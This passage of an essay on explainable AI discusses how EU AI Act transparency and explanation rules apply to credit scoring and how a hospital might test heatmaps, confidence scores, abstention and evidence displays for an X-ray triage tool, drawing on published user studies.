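| 86 | The bank must explain to an affected person the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but with a complication |

Article 13 does not require any particular explanation method. Clear instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limits and the meaning of its scores could largely satisfy it. The article doesn't mention faithfulness, but false explanations from the developer would do little to help the bank interpret the output.

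Article 14 concerns what the overseer can do. It mentions tools for interpreting outputs and requires that overseers can remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on those outputs. Adding feature attributions to the officer's screen would not be good evidence of compliance on its own, because explanations have often made people accept outputs whether they were right or wrong.

Article 86 applies even when a person makes the final decision, so it is broader than the GDPR right. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. To satisfy it, a bank might say that an AI score led it to refuse the application, that the officer did not override the score, and that high debts and a short credit history were the main grounds. The explanation has to be "clear and meaningful", which presumably rules out a false one. But the article requires an explanation of the decision and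 the AI's role in it, so it is less clear how closely the bank must describe the model's workings.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the Act, changed the dates in July 2026. The final text (Council of the EU, 2026) postpones the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 13 and 14. For credit scoring and the other uses that the Act lists as high-risk, these sections now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

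The Omnibus neither amends Article 86 nor names it among the postponed provisions. In Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable, the general start date is still 2 August 2026, so Article 86's right to an explanation appears to be in force already. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk is in a postponed section. A bank could argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027. An applicant could reply that legislators would have postponed Article 86 if they had meant to delay the right.

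Older systems may be exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private bank that keeps its old model has no such deadline. The Omnibus does not amend the GDPR, so someone the bank refuses using that model can still rely on the Dun & Bradstreet ruling if the decision was automated.

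## How should designers choose, test and present explanations?

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to produce output that users can interpret, but developers choose how to do this. Suppose a hospital wants a tool that checks new chest X-rays for a collapsed lung and labels each one "urgent" or "routine". The vendor offers to show a heatmap with every label. The design team can decide whether to include it in six steps:

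1. Name the user and the decision.
2. State what the user must be able to detect.
3. Choose an explanation that could reveal it.
4. Test whether the explanation is faithful.
5. Test it with users.
6. Monitor it in use.

### From the user to the heatmap

If the tool just reorders the queue and radiologists, the doctors who read medical images, start from the top, nobody makes a decision after the tool labels an X-ray and before a radiologist reads it. The team should leave out the heatmap because there is no decision for it to improve. Suppose instead that a duty radiologist sees the labels on a list and has a few seconds to decide whether to interrupt her work to open an X-ray at once.

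The team then has to say what she should notice. Many of the collapsed lungs in the training data might belong to patients who already had a chest drain, a tube that lets out trapped air. A tool that learned to look for the drain would raise alarms for patients already being treated and might mark untreated patients as routine. The developers should try to remove this fault before release. If they succeed, or if the team can't name any remaining fault that she could recognise in a few seconds, she doesn't need the heatmap.

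If the tool still relies partly on drains, its explanation has to look different when a drain caused the alarm. A heatmap might do this by highlighting the drain instead of the edge of the lung. But a heatmap can't help when the tool makes the more dangerous error of labelling an untreated collapsed lung as routine, because it doesn't mark signs that the tool missed. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from breast imaging, in which a radiologist who has found a lesion and is deciding whether to take a biopsy learns nothing from a map that highlights the lesion. It also cites Cynthia Rudin's example of a method that gave almost the same explanation for labelling a photograph of a dog "husky" as for labelling it "flute".

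The team can check this with little effort using mock-ups. If radiologists can't tell a justified alarm from one caused by a drain even with a perfectly drawn heatmap, there is no point in building the heatmap.

To test faithfulness, the developers digitally add drains to some X-rays and remove them from others. The heatmap should highlight the drain when it affects the tool's score and leave it dark when it doesn't. The developers also need a comparison model trained on data in which drains are equally common with and without a collapsed lung. If the heatmap highlights drains about as often for that model as for the tool, as happened with the watermarks in Clark and colleagues' experiments, the developers should drop the heatmap.

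A faithful heatmap must also help the radiologist, and earlier results on this are mixed. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heatmaps than with the AI's output alone. With heatmaps, they more often followed the AI's correct predictions and overruled its wrong ones. In the 2023 *JAMA* experiment, however, highlighted X-rays did not significantly protect clinicians from a biased model.

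The hospital therefore needs its own test. One group of radiologists should see the label and a confidence score, and another should see the heatmap as well. Before the test, the team should decide how much the heatmap must reduce the number of wrong labels radiologists accept, how many more correct labels they can reject, and how much more time they can take. If the heatmap misses any of these targets, the team should leave it out.

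### How many errors a user test needs

Suppose radiologists accept 50% of the tool's wrong labels without the heatmap, and the team wants to detect a fall to 40%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size (the test's power) and a 5% chance of a false positive if the heatmap makes no difference. The standard formula for the number of judgements in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

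where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With 0.5 and 0.4, this gives about 385, and a slightly more cautious version gives about 390. Detecting a fall to 45% would take about four times as many, because halving the difference quadruples its effect on the formula.

Only judgements of wrong labels count towards the 390. If the tool mislabels one X-ray in ten, each group has to judge about 3,900 X-rays. With only 100 X-rays per group, each group would see about ten errors, so the test could easily miss a large benefit or harm.

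The formula also assumes that the judgements are independent. But a radiologist who trusts the tool will tend to accept many of its errors, so her twentieth judgement adds less information than the first judgement of someone new. If each person judges m wrong labels and ρ is the correlation between one person's judgements, the team has to multiply the 390 by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

For radiologists who each judge 20 wrong labels, the numbers per group are roughly:

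| Correlation (ρ) | Judgements of wrong labels | Radiologists | X-rays if one label in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | 20 | 3,900 |
| 0.05 | 760 | 38 | 7,600 |
| 0.1 | 1,130 | 57 | 11,300 |
| 0.2 | 1,870 | 94 | 18,700 |

The correlation between one person's answers can be small. In a study of logic puzzles, *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (AAAI 2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.04 before people saw an AI's advice and 0.01 afterwards, and treated the answers as independent. But in a comparison between groups, a correlation of 0.04 would make 20 answers from one person worth only about 11 independent ones. These correlations are also for correctness, and people may differ more in how readily they accept bad advice.

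The team also needs many different wrong labels. If every radiologist sees the same four errors, the result may depend on something peculiar to those four X-rays.

The team could test 780 X-rays instead of 3,900 by making half of the labels wrong. However, radiologists who notice so many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work. The team can use the acceptance rates from this test to estimate accuracy at the real error rate, but it should confirm the estimate in a smaller trial with realistic errors.

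### Monitoring the heatmap in use

The hospital can go on testing after release because a radiologist eventually reads every X-ray, so the team soon learns which labels were wrong. With 200 X-rays a day and one error in ten, 390 wrong labels accumulate in about 20 days. (Some of the final readings should come from radiologists who haven't seen the label, since it might influence them too.)

The team can turn the heatmap off on randomly chosen shifts and compare how often radiologists accept wrong labels with and without it. The team should also repeat the drain test whenever the vendor updates the model or the hospital changes its equipment. If the benefit disappears or the heatmap stops tracking the drain, the team should remove the heatmap, even if radiologists are used to it.

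### Confidence scores

A heatmap also has to help the radiologist more than simpler aids would. A confidence score, for example, estimates how likely a label is to be right, which is what she wants to know. The score is calibrated if, say, 90% of labels scored at 90% are right.

Confidence scores need to be calibrated, but they also need to distinguish more reliable labels from less reliable ones. A tool that is right 90 times in 100 and gives every label a score of 90% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a user find the ten errors. Suppose the tool instead gives 80 labels a score of 98% and the other 20 a score of 58%, and these scores are also calibrated. It is still right 90 times in 100, but about eight of the ten errors are now among the 20 low-scoring labels, so the user can check those first.

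Fregosi and colleagues tested how much such scores matter. Their 184 participants answered 20 difficult puzzles alone, saw an AI's answer marked with high, medium or low confidence, and then answered again. The AI was right on half of the puzzles. On eight puzzles its confidence was high when it was right or low when it was wrong, and on seven it was the other way round. (On the remaining five, its confidence was medium.)

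The AI's advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles with helpful confidence levels, but by only 2 points on the seven with misleading ones. When the levels were misleading, people were more likely to abandon correct answers for wrong advice and far more likely to reject correct advice.

The 20-point gain is a best case because the confidence level on those eight puzzles always correctly showed whether to accept the advice. Even when scores are calibrated, one in ten answers with a score of 90% is wrong. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same confidence levels, so differences between the puzzles may explain some of the gap.

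People rated advice as more useful when the AI was confident (2.48 against 1.87 for low confidence on a four-point scale). Whether the confidence was justified made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). The hospital therefore can't rely on radiologists' complaints to reveal misleading scores, and has to compare the scores with the final readings. If the scores are reliable, the heatmap has to improve on them. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, explanations did not significantly improve on confidence scores.

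### Withholding uncertain labels

The tool could also abstain when its confidence is low. In the example above, it would label 80 X-rays with 98% accuracy and leave 20 to the radiologist. When developers estimate the benefit of abstaining, they often assume that people will judge the remaining cases as if the tool did not exist.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians. Each decided how to treat nine patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have up to three causes at once: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, one group saw the AI's prediction for every cause. The other group saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of any wrong prediction and a few right ones. Half of these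 six cases contained at least one prediction that the system would withhold. For the causes concerned, the results were:

| Measure | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients treated unnecessarily (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients left without a treatment they needed (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

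Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. They may also have focused on the causes for which they saw a prediction. In an exploratory analysis, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, so experience might help.

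A real tool would probably do worse than this one, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to find the wrong predictions. Some systems also rarely abstain when they should. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites studies in which medical language models often answered even when they were allowed to decline, and in which models that diagnosed well did not necessarily abstain sensibly.

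The duty radiologist could easily mistake a missing label on the list for "routine". The hospital could instead mark unlabelled X-rays "not assessed" and place them near the top, but it would have to test that design too.

### Evidence for and against

Miller proposed another alternative, "evaluative AI", in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The user chooses which hypotheses to explore, and the system provides evidence for and against each without necessarily recommending one. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes the usual approach, in which the system gives an answer and then justifies it, as "recommend and defend". *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies Miller's idea to images, with a tool that shows evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

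Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, measure this evidence with a quantity called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a finding x, it is

weight = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

so a positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it.

Suppose an X-ray shows a thin line near the edge of the lung, and such lines appear in 60% of X-rays with a collapsed lung and 3% of the rest. The ratio is 20, and its base-10 logarithm gives the line a weight of 1.3. But the X-ray also shows lung markings beyond the line, which suggests that the line is only a fold of skin. If these markings appear in 8% of X-rays with a collapsed lung and 80% of the rest, their weight is −1. If 5% of patients have a collapsed lung, the line alone raises the chance to about 51%. Both findings together put it at about 10%, provided they are independent within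 each group of patients. A display that showed only the line to support the label "urgent" would leave out the evidence that should change the radiologist's mind.

Le and colleagues tested the idea with 302 people who judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI misjudged half of them. People who saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence behind it agreed with 74% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 53% for people who saw evidence on all three prices and no recommendation. The second group also disagreed with more of the AI's right answers (24% against 18%). They took no longer than the first group.

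That trade-off looks good only because the AI was wrong so often. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong 10% of the time, showing them evidence on every option would stop them from agreeing with about two wrong answers in every 100 cases, but would make them disagree with about six right ones. The two effects would balance if the AI were wrong about a quarter of the time. The hospital might still choose to show the evidence if missing a collapsed lung did much more harm than a false alarm.

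The evidence itself can also mislead. In a smaller follow-up experiment, the evidence for one house strongly suggested a medium price when the true price was high, and all the participants followed it.

Later results are less favourable. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked people to estimate the chance that someone earned more than the median income. Participants could click to see the evidence for and against. They engaged with it only superficially, and their estimates did not significantly improve.

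Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people word puzzles and asked whether a given theme was present. Some had no AI, some received recommendations from an AI that was 70% accurate, and some explored evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so Benk and Miller looked at how much evidence people required before saying yes. If Z converts a percentage into its position on a bell curve, H is the share of real themes a person accepted, and F is the share of false ones they accepted, the threshold is

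c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

A lower threshold, c, means that people need less evidence. Compared with having no AI, recommendations lowered the threshold by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation did not change the threshold significantly, but people took 48.5 seconds per puzzle with it, compared with 28.9 seconds with recommendations alone. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their knowledge did not affect their threshold.

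If a radiologist catches 80% of urgent X-rays and raises false alarms for 20% of the others, a shift of 0.34 would increase those rates to 88% and 31%. Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", but a lower threshold could be better when a missed case is much worse than a false alarm. Participants without AI required a lot of evidence, so their threshold was not necessarily right. The duty radiologist has only a few seconds for each label, so the slower design is a poor fit for her list, though it might suit the full reading.

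### Shown by default or on request

A button that opens the explanation keeps the screen uncluttered, but people may not press it. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) shows that some people have a reason not to. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that 2,512 people acted as loan officers for a private US lender and reviewed pairs of unemployed borrowers who each wanted a $10,000 loan. The loans were real. An AI rated one borrower in each pair low risk and the other high risk. Participants could follow the AI or treat the borrowers equally, and many could choose whether to see an explanation first.

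Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that in a study of AI-assisted lending decisions, about 80% of participants looked at the AI's prediction, but only about 45% looked at the explanation when they had the choice. Some participants received a fixed 50-cent bonus, while others received a dollar only if the loan was repaid. Altiorem's summary of the study, *Preference for explainable AI*, says that those paid for repayment looked at the predictions more often but were 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanations. This difference in avoidance almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' race and gender, so a general dislike of extra information doesn't account for it.

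Participants who saw an explanation showing that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating the two borrowers equally. Chan interprets the avoidance as wilful ignorance, since people who don't know that a recommendation is discriminatory can follow it with an easier conscience. The study used online participants with a dollar at stake, so the size of the effect might differ among real loan officers, though their employers often reward them in a similar way.

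People can also neglect explanations without any such motive. In a second experiment, Chan asked what participants would pay to learn whether a two-year gap in employment had caused an AI to rate a loan as high risk. Participants then learned that the borrower had spent the gap studying for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap had caused the rating, the rating was too pessimistic. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when someone guided them through the reasoning. Similarly, a radiologist who knows that a patient already has a drain might ignore the heatmap, although she could learn the most from seeing that the drain caused the alarm.

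If an explanation is meant to expose discrimination, a bank shouldn't rely on loan officers to request it when their bonuses depend on repayment. It could show the explanation by default and also send it to an auditor. The argument for a default display is weaker for the X-ray tool, because a heatmap that everyone sees can also lead everyone to accept wrong labels. The hospital should test the version it plans to release, since a heatmap that helps when it is always visible may not help when users have to click a button to see it.

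### Should post hoc explanation be abandoned?

In February 2026, Afroogh and colleagues argued that researchers should stop trying to win users' trust with post hoc explanations. Their main argument extends Rudin's objection that a simple model of a complex one is either redundant or partly wrong. They say that if it is partly wrong, people need another explanation for the mismatch, and so on without end.

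They also argue that explanations simple enough for users leave out too much. Like Oh and Jin, they argue that even a faithful explanation describes the model and not the disease. Asking experts to check the explanations would not solve this, because an unfaithful explanation that experts approve is just "expert-endorsed misinformation".

Afroogh and colleagues would have experts verify a system's outputs rather than rely on explanations of them. Patients safely took paracetamol for decades, although nobody fully understood how it works, because clinical trials had shown that it worked. Similarly, experts would test an AI's outputs against known results, certify it for particular uses and audit it afterwards. Developers would still use attribution methods to study models. Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that certification could cause delays, reproduce a profession's biases or fall under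 the control of powerful interests.

The argument about endless explanations is too strong. If a heatmap highlights the drain in 90% of the cases where the drain caused an alarm and in 5% of the others, a radiologist who knows these figures can use it without a further explanation of its errors. Certification can establish that the tool is right 90 times in 100, but not whether the label in front of her is one of the ten errors. Afroogh and colleagues also include evaluative AI among their alternatives, although it can depend on the methods they want to keep away from users. For example, the evidence that Kornowicz showed participants consisted of SHAP values.

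Hatherley and colleagues replied to earlier versions of this critique in 2025. They argue that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's reasoning, if it helps doctors predict how the output would change or judge when to follow the output. People rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't describe how the experts reached a judgement either.

Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with human experts. A manager might cite a lack of money when rejecting an upgrade, when the real reason is fear of losing influence. Lack of money could be a good reason to reject it, but finding the money would not change the decision. Similarly, an unfaithful explanation might help a doctor weigh a diagnosis, but it would not help anyone who needs to know what would change the output.

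Their best evidence is the 4.7-point gain among radiologists, which counts against abandoning explanations everywhere. But that is one experiment, and Haag's average across many experiments was equivalent to less than one point. A team that wants to show users an explanation should therefore have to show that it helps, and leave it out otherwise. A hospital can leave it out, but a US lender must give the people it refuses its actual reasons, whether or not an explanation would help its own loan officers.
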